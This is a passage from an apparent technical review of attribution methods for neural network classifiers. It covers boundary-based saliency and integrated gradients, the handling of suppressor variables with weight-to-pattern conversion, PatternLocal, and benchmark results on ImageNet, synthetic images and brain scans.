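A ReLU network can compute it, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The second term is never below 1, so the label is A exactly when x₁ is positive. But at the input (1, 1) the second term is smaller and the gradient is (0, 1), so the attribution goes entirely to x₂, which can never change the label. The formula in this cell is 1 + x₂, which would reach zero at x₂ = −1, but the ReLU is zero for x₂ ≤ 0, so the term stays at 1 there.

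Wang and colleagues see a sign that such failures are common in real networks. Attacks that alter an image to change its label usually work better if they recompute the gradient after every small step than if they take one large step, which suggests that the first gradient often points the wrong way.

If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, then the gradient at the input differs from the normal at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance between the two points. Robust networks, which are trained on deliberately altered images to keep their labels under small changes, tend to have steadier gradients, so Wang and colleagues expected their gradients to match their boundaries better. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average gap between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the boundary was 8.48 for a standard network and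 0.41 for a robust one. Part of this difference may be an effect of scale, since robust training also tends to make gradients smaller, and the gap between two small vectors is small whichever way they point.

### Two methods that start from the boundary

Let x′ be the closest input to x that gets a different label. It lies just across the boundary, so calculations can use it as the nearest boundary point. Wang and colleagues use it to define two attribution methods.

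A **Boundary-based Saliency Map** (BSM) is the gradient at the boundary point instead of at the input:

φᵢ = ∂f(x′)/∂x′ᵢ

**Boundary-based Integrated Gradients** (BIG) is integrated gradients with the boundary point x′ as the baseline. It averages the gradients of the cells along the path from x′ to the input, weighting each gradient by the share of the path that lies in its cell.

BIG also spares the user from having to choose a baseline. In one photograph of a white dog and a black dog, which the network labelled "Labrador retriever", integrated gradients with a black baseline gave the white dog's body positive scores and the black dog a mixture of positive and negative ones. BIG put more weight on the black dog, and a follow-up test that masked part of the picture supported this. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) gives a more general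 reason to choose a baseline like BIG's, which is that if the baseline always changes the output, attribution becomes a search for the features that change the decision.

For a linear function, the nearest boundary point has an exact formula, which *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states as a lemma:

x′ = x − (f(x) / ‖w‖²) w

For the target score f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, the input (2, 1) has a score of 4. The weight vector is (2, 1) and its squared length is 5, so the nearest boundary point is (2, 1) − 0.8 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2). BSM gives (2, 1), the same as the plain gradient. BIG gives 2 × 1.6 and 1 × 0.8, or (3.2, 0.8), which adds up to the score of 4. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give (4, 1), which adds up to 5 because the zero baseline has a score of −1 and lies in the other class's region. The path from zero to the input happens to pass through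 (0.4, 0.2), and the extra (0.8, 0.2) accumulates before that point.

Both methods give x₁ four times as much credit as x₂ here, but this is a coincidence. They can divide the credit differently for other inputs with the same score of 4.

| Input | Nearest boundary point | BIG | Integrated gradients from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | (3.2, 0.8) | (4, 1) |
| (0, 5) | (−1.6, 4.2) | (3.2, 0.8) | (0, 5) |
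| (3, −1) | (1.4, −1.8) | (3.2, 0.8) | (6, −1) |

For a linear model, BIG divides the credit in proportion to the squared weights, whatever the input's values are. It also never counts a feature as evidence against the predicted label. At (3, −1), the negative value of x₂ lowers the score compared with zero, yet x₂ still gets 0.8. These scores describe which features one would change to flip the label with the smallest movement, rather than which of the input's values support or oppose the label.

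That is arguably the right behaviour for the question of which side of the boundary an input is on. In the example with the minimum, the nearest boundary point to (1, 1) is (0, 1). BSM gives (3, 0) and BIG gives (2, 0), so both correctly ignore x₂, while integrated gradients from zero give (1.5, 0.5). BIG also correctly gives x₂ zero attribution for both of the earlier classifiers, whose score differences were 2x₁ and 2x₁(1 + x₂²).

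When there are more than two classes, BSM may not be normal to the boundary. Wang and colleagues take the gradient of the predicted class's score, but the boundary is where two scores are equal, and only the gradient of their difference is sure to be normal to it. With the earlier scores z_A = 3x₁ + x₂ and z_B = x₁ + x₂, the boundary's normal points along x₁, but the BSM for A's score is (3, 1). BIG avoids the problem in this case. At the input (1, 4), the nearest boundary point is (0, 4), and x₂ gets no credit because it has the same value at both points.

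BIG also depends on more than the class regions. Two classifiers with score differences of x₁ + x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)(1 + x₁²) have identical regions, and the nearest boundary point to (1, 1) is (0, 0) for both. BIG gives (1, 1) for the first but about (2.67, 1.33) for the second. The regions determine where the path starts, but the attributions also depend on how the score difference rises along it. BSM gives (1, 1) for both classifiers here, so it is the purer boundary method.

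### Searching for the nearest boundary point

There is no simple way to calculate x′ in a deep network. Wang and colleagues cite a proof in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) that the search is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that even approximation is hard for one common measure of distance. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n for a network with n neurons. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easier.

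People instead borrow attack methods from security research. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that its label changes, and an attack is a procedure for finding one. Wang and colleagues ran three attacks on each image and kept the closest adversarial example. The first, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps that make the correct label less likely while staying within a fixed distance of the original. They ran it with several distances. As *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) notes, an adversarial example gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because there may always be a closer one.

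On CIFAR-10, the first attack alone found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.412 from a standard network's images, and adding a second attack cut the average to 0.120. On ImageNet, the second attack made almost no difference for the standard network, and the search found an adversarial example for only 72.1% of images. For the other 27.9%, the procedure returned the last point of the first attack as the baseline. That point still had the original label, so it was not across a class boundary.

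Distances are much easier to handle along a single straight line. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that splits a line between two inputs into the exact segments on which a ReLU network is linear, so it can find every point on the line where the label changes. They applied it to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a range that otherwise got "weak left". Sampling points along the same line had missed this stretch.

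The algorithm also gives exact integrated gradients, since the gradient is constant on each segment. The usual approximations had relative errors of 25% to 45%. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, was more accurate for the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues used this rule with 20 points for BIG, so the position of x′ is the more serious source of error.

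### Results on ImageNet in 2021 and 2024

Wang and colleagues tested their methods in 2021 on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using a standard and a robust version of ResNet50, a common image network. People had drawn a box around the object in each photograph. The table shows two of the measures, the share of all positive attribution that fell inside the box and the share of the attribution inside the box that was positive. The smoothed gradient averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), by Pan and colleagues, is another boundary method. It collects gradients along the winding path of an attack instead of along a straight line.

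| Method | Positive attribution inside box: standard | Same: robust | Attribution in box that is positive: standard | Same: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| BSM | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| AGI | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| BIG | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

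BIG did well, but BSM did worse than the theory predicts. If the normal of the nearest boundary is the faithful explanation and the plain gradient often misses it, BSM should beat the plain gradient, especially on the standard network, where the two differ most. Instead, they performed equally. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece of boundary isn't enough and that BIG works because it includes more of them. But most of the gradients that BIG averages come from cells between the boundary and the input, and Wang and colleagues describe these as normals to extensions of local boundaries, which is the same fault they found with the plain gradient. BIG may gain mainly from having a baseline close to the input, and a comparison with nearby baselines that aren't on a boundary would help to settle this.

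The last two columns are weak evidence, because BIG tends to produce positive scores whether or not it has found the right features. In the linear example, all its scores were positive by construction. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the choice of reference point explains some of BIG's advantage.

Comparing images within the standard network supports the theory better. On images where the plain gradient was closer to its boundary version, more of its positive attribution fell inside the box, with a correlation of 0.46. For integrated gradients and BIG, the correlation was 0.30. Both correlations are moderate, and they don't show that matching the boundary more closely improves the map.

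BIG did less well in a later comparison. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. The insertion test restores pixels to a blank image in order of attributed importance, and the deletion test removes them from the original in the same order. Both track the class probability. A good method has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Each cell of the table gives insertion first, then deletion.

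| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.32 / 0.26 |
| Plain gradient | 0.31 / 0.10 | 0.13 / 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.30 / 0.24 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.19 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.02 | 0.13 / 0.02 | 0.46 / 0.16 |
| BIG | 0.21 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.37 / 0.26 |
| AGI | 0.40 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.06 | 0.33 / 0.05 | 0.52 / 0.24 |
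| Local Attribution | 0.54 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.05 | 0.42 / 0.04 | 0.67 / 0.23 |

BIG beat integrated gradients on insertion for every network but did worse on deletion for three of the four. The plain gradient, which BIG was meant to improve on, scored higher than BIG on insertion for three networks. AGI beat BIG in all eight comparisons, although BIG had put more of its attribution on the object in the 2021 test. Which of the two boundary methods is better therefore depends on the kind of test.

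Zhu and colleagues' own method, Local Attribution, got the best insertion scores. It uses attack steps to explore a small box around the input, whether or not a boundary runs through it. Zhu and colleagues object that the long attacks in AGI and similar methods end at inputs the model was never meant to handle. That is a fair worry, but their definition of such inputs is too broad. It covers any altered input that no longer gets the original label, so an ordinary photograph of a cat would qualify if the original showed a dog.

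### Is the nearest boundary point a sensible reference?

As on CIFAR-10, the nearest boundary point to an ImageNet photograph is usually a nearly identical picture. On the standard ImageNet network, the average distance to the adversarial examples was 0.548, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for this network, this distance changes each colour value by about a third of one brightness level out of 256. BIG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the change in that pixel, so the map shows which parts of an imperceptible pattern matter most to the network.

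Long before BIG, Sundararajan and colleagues warned against baselines of this kind. A picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero, then used as the baseline for a picture of an elephant. The attributions could then contain artefacts of the alteration. They wanted the baseline to contain no signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input. A boundary point is neutral in a different sense, since the classifier scores two classes equally there, but the point may contain strong evidence for both.

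Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose a baseline that ideally lies on the class boundary, as close to the input as possible, and within the data distribution to avoid unnatural inputs. They search for candidates by starting from a real example and stepping towards randomly chosen examples of the other class. They turn back whenever the label flips and take smaller steps as the probability approaches one half. They also want the path from baseline to input to cross no further boundary, because the gradients at a second crossing would distort the average.

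Some evidence suggests that more natural boundary points exist. When Humayun and colleagues sampled points on the boundary between tops and trousers in a set of small clothing images, they got ambiguous pictures with features of both. But some of the points on the boundary between the digits 2 and 3 were clearly 3s.

Morasso and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data with two classes. The most realistic set had 2,500 simulated brain images, each with 5,290 pixels, 53 of which carried information. The recommended baseline gave only positive scores, while a random baseline gave both positive and negative ones. They count the uniform sign as a benefit, since medical users need to know what a score's sign means. But using the nearest boundary point as the baseline tends to produce positive scores, so positive scores alone aren't enough to conclude that the method found the 53 pixels.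 If the closest boundary point lies outside the data, the user has to choose between that point and a more distant one that lies within the data.

Another problem is that one boundary point represents very little of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues searched perpendicular directions around CIFAR-10 images and found that the distance to the boundary grew only slowly after the first few. They also tried random directions in between, and in most of them the boundary was only slightly farther away. If the boundary were a single flat surface, moving at right angles to its normal would never reach it. Near ordinary images, the boundary instead surrounds the input on many sides, which makes the linear argument for one special vector much weaker. A slightly different search could find another point almost as close and produce a different map.

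Paiton and colleagues found that the class boundary curves more near adversarial examples than between two real test images. Robust training flattened the boundary in both places, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that boundary and ordinary attributions become more similar in robust networks.

For tabular data, a more basic difficulty is that the nearest boundary point depends on the units. Suppose x₁ in the linear example is a length in centimetres, and we convert it to millimetres. The classifier's formula becomes 0.2x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the input (2, 1) becomes (20, 1). Every object keeps its label and score, but the nearest boundary point is now about (19.2, −2.8). The BIG scores change from (3.2, 0.8) to about (0.15, 3.85), which makes x₂ the important feature. Integrated gradients from zero still give (4, 1). Units matter less for photographs, because pixels share a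 common scale. But patient records mix ages with cholesterol levels, so someone has to decide how many years of age equal one unit of cholesterol when measuring distance, and the explanation depends on that choice.

### Proving that a label holds throughout a region

The "space explanations" of Labbaf and colleagues describe part of a class region with a formula, so they don't require a search for a nearest point. In the example with the minimum, the formula would be x₁ > 0, which covers the whole region of class A and doesn't include x₂. Changing units changes the numbers in such a formula but not the inputs it covers.

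Labbaf and colleagues derive the formula from a proof. They write the network as a set of logical constraints and add the claim that the label differs from the predicted class. They then fix every feature at one patient's values. Since the network does predict that class for this patient, the constraints contradict each other, and a solver can prove it. Craig interpolation extracts from the proof a looser condition on the features that still produces the contradiction, and this condition is the explanation.

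Earlier methods with such guarantees mostly gave a separate range for each feature, in effect fitting boxes inside a region. For the linear classifier 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, the condition "x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ > 0" guarantees class A but leaves out inputs such as (0, 5), where a large x₂ makes up for a small x₁. The formula 2x₁ + x₂ > 1 covers these inputs too. On the heart-attack network, computing the ranges took about 40 solver calls per patient and left a fifth of the features fixed at their exact values. The new method took one call, and with most of the algorithms tried it freed all of the features.

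A user can make the result readable by letting only two features vary and fixing the others at the patient's values. One such formula linked a high predicted risk to greater age combined with lower blood pressure. The formula holds only for patients whose other features match this patient's.

Different explanations can carry the same guarantee, though. The most cautious algorithm freed no features, so its formula covered only the original patient. The most permissive one produced formulas with more than 67,000 inequalities for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Regions from different algorithms often overlapped without either containing the other, and all were correct. The guarantee also extends to every possible input, including combinations of measurements that no patient could have, so a region's size is a poor measure of how many real patients it covers.

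Labbaf and colleagues also found that enlarging the digit images from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels had little effect on the running time, but going from one hidden layer to four increased it considerably. ResNet50 has about 50 layers, so for image networks like it, an approximate search for a single boundary point is still the practical option.

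## When a model uses a feature unrelated to the class

A classifier can depend heavily on a feature that carries no information about the class by itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good classifier uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading. Age is then a suppressor variable, a feature that has no association with the class but that a model still uses because it cancels noise in another feature.

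Most attribution methods give age some credit in a case like this. Researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake.

### A perfect classifier that needs a noise reading

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, reduce the problem to two features. Let the class y be +1 or −1 with equal odds, and let n be Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1 that is independent of y. The features are

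x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

For instance, one sensor (x₁) might record a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, while a second (x₂) records only the heartbeat. The classifier f(x) = x₁ − x₂ recovers the class y perfectly. The sign of x₁ alone gives the right class 84% of the time, and x₂ alone does no better than chance.

The gradient of f is (1, −1), so both features look equally important. But the covariance with the class is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The weights describe how the classifier computes its output, which can depend on a feature that doesn't vary with the class.

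When y is +1 and n is −2, the features are (−1, −2). x₁ alone points to the wrong class, and x₂ corrects it by showing that the noise was strongly negative. The table shows the scores that several methods give for this input.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME, baseline of zero | −1 | 2 |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | −1 | 2 |
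| SHAP, respecting the link between the features | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| BIG (baseline at the nearest boundary point) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariance with the class | 1 | 0 |

The two versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in an unknown feature: the first draws its value from the whole dataset, and the second uses only cases that match the known feature. In the second version, the expected output given x₁ = −1 is −0.76, and adding x₂ raises it to 1. Averaging this rise of 1.76 with the zero change that x₂ causes when it is added first gives 0.88. So SHAP still credits the suppressor when it accounts for correlations, and at this input it gives the suppressor most of the credit.

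Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a more general version in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). In their version, the noise in the two features has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best linear classifier gives x₂ a weight of −c s₁/s₂ times the weight on x₁. The weight on the suppressor is therefore zero only if the noise is uncorrelated, and it can be larger than the weight on x₁.

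Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the class averages differ only in the first feature, yet the best linear classifier gives the second feature twice as much weight. This weighting works better because the weighted combination has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first feature alone.

### Turning weights into a pattern

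Haufe and colleagues call the weights of a linear classifier a filter, since they extract a signal from the features. They contrast this with a pattern, which describes how strongly the extracted signal shows up in each feature. To get from one to the other, they reverse the direction of the model. After subtracting each feature's mean, write the input as

x = a f(x) + e

where a is the pattern and e is whatever does not covary with the output. Taking the covariance of both sides with f(x) removes e and leaves Cov(x, f(x)) = a Var(f(x)). For a linear model with weights w, the left-hand side equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The pattern is therefore

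a = Σw / Var(f(x))

In the example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. This gives

Σw = (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

The output equals y, which has variance 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0). It assigns the suppressor a value of 0 and matches the covariance between the features and the class.

This agreement depends on the quality of the classifier. A poorer classifier that uses x₁ alone, with weights (1, 0), has an output variance of 2 and a pattern of (2, 1) / 2, or (1, ½). The pattern gives x₂ a weight of ½, even though the classifier does not use x₂ and x₂ is unrelated to the class, because both the output and x₂ contain the noise n. The pattern gives a suppressor zero only if the classifier has removed the noise.

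Haufe and colleagues show that, for a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares, the class label can replace the model's output in the covariance. The pattern is then proportional to each feature's covariance with the class, which requires no trained classifier. So in the case where the pattern works best, it mainly describes the data.

Wilming and colleagues found a few other methods that give the suppressor zero in their problem. One is the M-plot, which shows the model's average output among cases with a given value of a feature. These methods also use the training data. The M-plot has the same weakness as the pattern, since for the classifier that uses x₁ alone, the average output at a given x₂ is x₂ itself.

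Neuroscientists use the conversion. For example, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* trained classifiers on connections between brain regions and converted the weights into patterns before interpreting them physiologically.

It is less clear how often suppressors make an explanation misleading in practice. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) divided recordings from 38 electrodes in one resting patient's brain into two made-up conditions. They added an artificial signal to some electrodes in one condition, varying its strength and the number of electrodes that carried it, and trained two kinds of linear classifier. Electrodes without the signal received misleadingly high weights only when the signal was weak, and they rarely ranked among the top ten. This makes sense, because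 cancelling noise helps a classifier little when the signal is already clear.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concede that it is hard to know how strong the signal is in a real problem. Testing electrodes one at a time also produced false positives, and these appeared when the signal was strong. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) likewise concludes that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and probably varies a lot between fields.

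### Patterns for every neuron

A deep network has no single set of weights to convert, so in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) computed a pattern for each neuron, using the covariance between its inputs and its output. Many of these neurons feed into a ReLU, which discards negative outputs, so they need to filter out noise only when their output is positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimated separate patterns for positive and negative outputs.

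Computing a gradient means working backwards from the output to the pixels, multiplying by each layer's weights. The PatternNet method multiplies by the patterns instead, and PatternAttribution multiplies by the product of each weight and its pattern value. Both give (1, 0) for the single-layer classifier x₁ − x₂.

With two layers, PatternNet can be wrong even on this problem. Suppose the first layer copies x₁ and x₂, and the second subtracts x₂ from x₁. The second layer's pattern is (1, 0), so PatternNet propagates back only through the neuron that copies x₁. That neuron's pattern is (1, ½) because its output still contains noise, so PatternNet gives x₂ a score of ½. PatternAttribution still gives (1, 0) because that neuron has zero weight on x₂.

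Kindermans and colleagues tested their ideas on VGG-16, using ImageNet photographs. They subtracted the estimated signal from each neuron's input and checked how well the remainder still predicted the neuron's output. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction removed little more information than using random directions, while the learned patterns removed much more. This is good evidence that weights and patterns differ in real networks, but weaker evidence for the quality of the patterns, because the researchers had fitted them to do well on this measure, though on other images.

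Another experiment replaced patches of each photograph with their average colour, starting with the patches that had the highest attribution. The network's confidence fell fastest when the attributions came from PatternAttribution with separate positive and negative patterns. With a single pattern per neuron, PatternAttribution did worse than the methods it was meant to improve on, although a single pattern is exactly right for the linear example.

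### From a local surrogate to a local pattern

PatternLocal, from Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, avoids the individual neurons. It applies the linear conversion to a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input. The method has four steps:

1. Describe the input with fewer features if necessary, for instance by grouping the pixels of an image into patches.
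2. Fit a linear surrogate with weights w near the input, using LIME, a version of SHAP or the gradient.
3. Run the surrogate on the training examples, giving more weight to examples close to the input.
4. Compute the weighted covariance between each feature and the surrogate's output, and divide it by the weighted variance of that output plus a small constant λ for stability.

The result is

a = Cov(x, w·x) / (Var(w·x) + λ)

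Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's output in the last step because using the true labels would explain the task and not the model.

One toy problem has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a noise term d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. An ideal classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), where x₃ only cancels noise. The gradient weights of this product always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0, and the weight on x₃ is usually not zero. But the covariance of x₃ with the surrogate's output is the variance of d times (w₁ − w₂ + w₃), which is zero. PatternLocal therefore assigns x₃ an attribution of zero.

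This calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, and they change when nearby examples are given more weight. Suppose that d has variance 1, the weighting is a Gaussian curve of width 1 around the input, and the surrogate's weights are (2, 1, −1). The pattern is then proportional to (11, 7, −2). The suppressor's score falls from half the size of x₁'s to less than a fifth, but not to zero. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the examples in it spread out about equally in every direction, and the pattern becomes proportional to the surrogate's weights. PatternLocal therefore has to include examples fairly far from the input to remove a suppressor, which makes the explanation less local.

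### Results on images with known answers

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) presents a benchmark of artificial images in which the pixels that carry the class signal are known. On this benchmark, popular attribution methods often did not significantly outperform random maps or simple edge detectors, which find outlines in an image without using any classifier.

Gjølbye and colleagues used a version with 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each contains one or two small block shapes, like the pieces in Tetris, on a noisy background. They set three tasks:

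- In the linear task, a T shape near the top left indicates one class and an L shape near the bottom right indicates the other.
- In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they are both bright, both dark or one of each.
- In the rigid task, the T or L shape can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.

The noise was either independent from pixel to pixel or smoothed across neighbouring pixels. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a background pixel then carries information about the noise on top of a nearby shape. All the classifiers were at least 90% accurate. The attribution maps were scored by the earth mover's distance, which is how far the attribution would have to move to reach the right pixels, and by the share of attribution outside those pixels.

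PatternLocal did clearly better than the other methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, except on the rigid task with smoothed noise, where it beat the other attribution methods but was no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse. In a further test on the XOR task, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. The maps from every other method got worse, while PatternLocal's stayed about as good.

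That last test is the best evidence that PatternLocal deals with suppressors. But removing suppressors can't be the whole reason for its success, since in the example images its advantage was most visible with independent noise, which contains no suppressors. Averaging over many training images may also produce cleaner maps. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods by comparing their maps with the correct answers on a separate set of images, which nobody could do in a real application. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one and the plain gradient had none.

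The results were less favourable on 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions, where the classifier had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. The table gives the two measures, for which lower values are better, first for whole maps and then for only the areas that scored above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside lesions, whole map | Distance, top areas | Share outside lesions, top areas |
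|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

On whole maps, PatternLocal did only slightly better than LIME and worse than every other method, including the edge detector. It had the lowest distance in the top areas. Integrated gradients put much less of its attribution outside the lesions, but its results varied widely between scans. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the top areas more realistic because people mostly look at the brightest parts of a map. Even so, the table does not support their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

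PatternLocal also needs training examples that line up with the input. Brain scans usually do, because hospitals take them from standard angles. In ordinary photographs, the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one picture and a sofa in the next, so a covariance computed at that pixel means little.

### Maps that follow the brightest thing in the picture

Both the weights and the pattern are supposed to reveal something about what the model learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution maps do so at all. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was unrelated to the class but could act as a suppressor.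 The third had no watermarks.

They trained 25 networks per version, with five random starts for each of five splits of the data. The table shows the networks' performance, measured as the percentage chance that a network gives a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat.

| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
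| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first row shows that networks trained with the informative watermark relied on it, since they did much worse when it no longer indicated the class. If attribution maps reveal what a network has learned, these networks' maps should show far more attribution on the watermark.

Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients and four related methods, comparing maps for the same photographs with and without the watermark. For each map, they divided the average absolute attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative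 or uninformative in training explained only 2% or 3%.

The watermark received the most attribution in networks trained on images without one. Clark and colleagues conclude that the attribution maps mainly follow salience (how much something stands out in the image) and note that the maps resembled an edge detector's output.

As a control, they reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed much the same. But two methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), now put less attribution on the area when the watermark was there. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. Deconvolution and a second version of LRP still put more attribution on the watermark.

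A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, altered the lightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave more attribution to lightness in brighter images, whether or not lightness had been a clue during training; deconvolution was again the exception.

The reversal occurs for integrated gradients because, with the usual baseline of zero, its scores grow with the pixel values. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such maps to look for watermarks, but a different baseline might reduce it.

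The evidence does not fully support the claim that the maps are largely independent of the model. The watermark affected even the networks that had never seen one, as shown by their lower scores in the last row of the table, so some attribution to it was correct. Comparing each map with how much the watermark changed that network's output would distinguish misleading maps from accurate maps of an unexpected reaction. The study also used one type of network and default settings. Still, the networks in the first row clearly relied on the watermark in a way the others did not, yet the maps hardly differed between informative and uninformative watermarks.

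### Is it wrong to credit a suppressor?

Gjølbye and colleagues count it as a false positive when a method gives credit to a suppressor. The 2026 paper by Haufe and colleagues calls the underlying rule the statistical association property. It requires any feature with a non-zero score to be statistically associated with the class. Haufe and colleagues argue that people already assume this when they read attribution maps. A doctor who sees that a cancer classifier relied on a feature unrelated to cancer may reject the classifier, even if it was sensibly using that feature to remove noise.

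The reply is that the credit is correct about the model. At the input (−1, −2), the classifier x₁ − x₂ has a score of 1. Changing only x₂ to 0 gives a score of −1 and flips the label, so it would be strange to say that x₂ didn't matter. One requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues set for integrated gradients makes this reply precise. If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. With (−1, 0) as the baseline, x₂ must therefore get credit, which violates the statistical association property. No method can satisfy both rules, so a better algorithm won't settle the dispute.

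Haufe and colleagues answer that x₂ may never change alone. If both sensors pick up the heartbeat, a stronger heartbeat raises x₁ and x₂ by the same amount and the classifier's output stays the same. The output is also statistically independent of x₂. They therefore question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature. Both sides are right, but they consider different changes. The label changes if someone edits the recorded value of x₂, but not if the heartbeat that produced it changes.

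If an attribution map is meant to show which features are related to the class, it is fair to call credit given to an unrelated feature a false positive. That criticism doesn't apply to a gradient, which is meant only to describe the function the model computes.

The statistical association property also has a problem, because it considers one feature at a time. In the toy problem for PatternLocal, the class depends on whether two signals have the same sign, so neither x₁ nor x₂ alone helps predict it. Read literally, the property forbids giving credit to any of the three features, including the two that carry the signals. Haufe and colleagues report that various researchers have proposed using explanations to find unknown interactions between genes that are related to a disease. The problem matters for this use because a gene might be relevant only through such an interaction.

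Extending the rule to combinations of features would readmit the suppressor, which is also informative once x₁ is known. Distinguishing the two cases requires some knowledge of how the data were generated, which Gjølbye and colleagues had because they designed the images.

### Who needs which answer

Haufe and colleagues think the field has gone wrong by inventing algorithms first and looking for uses afterwards. They want researchers to start by asking what users need to know, state that need as a formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers should then analyze the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers before working on secondary qualities such as stability. The suppressor example is a good argument for this order, since the right score for x₂ depends on what the user wants to do.

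An engineer deciding which sensors to keep needs to know what the model uses. Without x₂, the best accuracy in the example drops from 100% to 84%, so a map that gave x₂ zero would mislead the engineer. Anyone asking what happens if a sensor fails or an attacker tampers with it needs the same information. In their 2013 paper, Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about devices that let paralysed patients communicate through brain signals. The priority there is to extract the signal accurately, and the weights do that.

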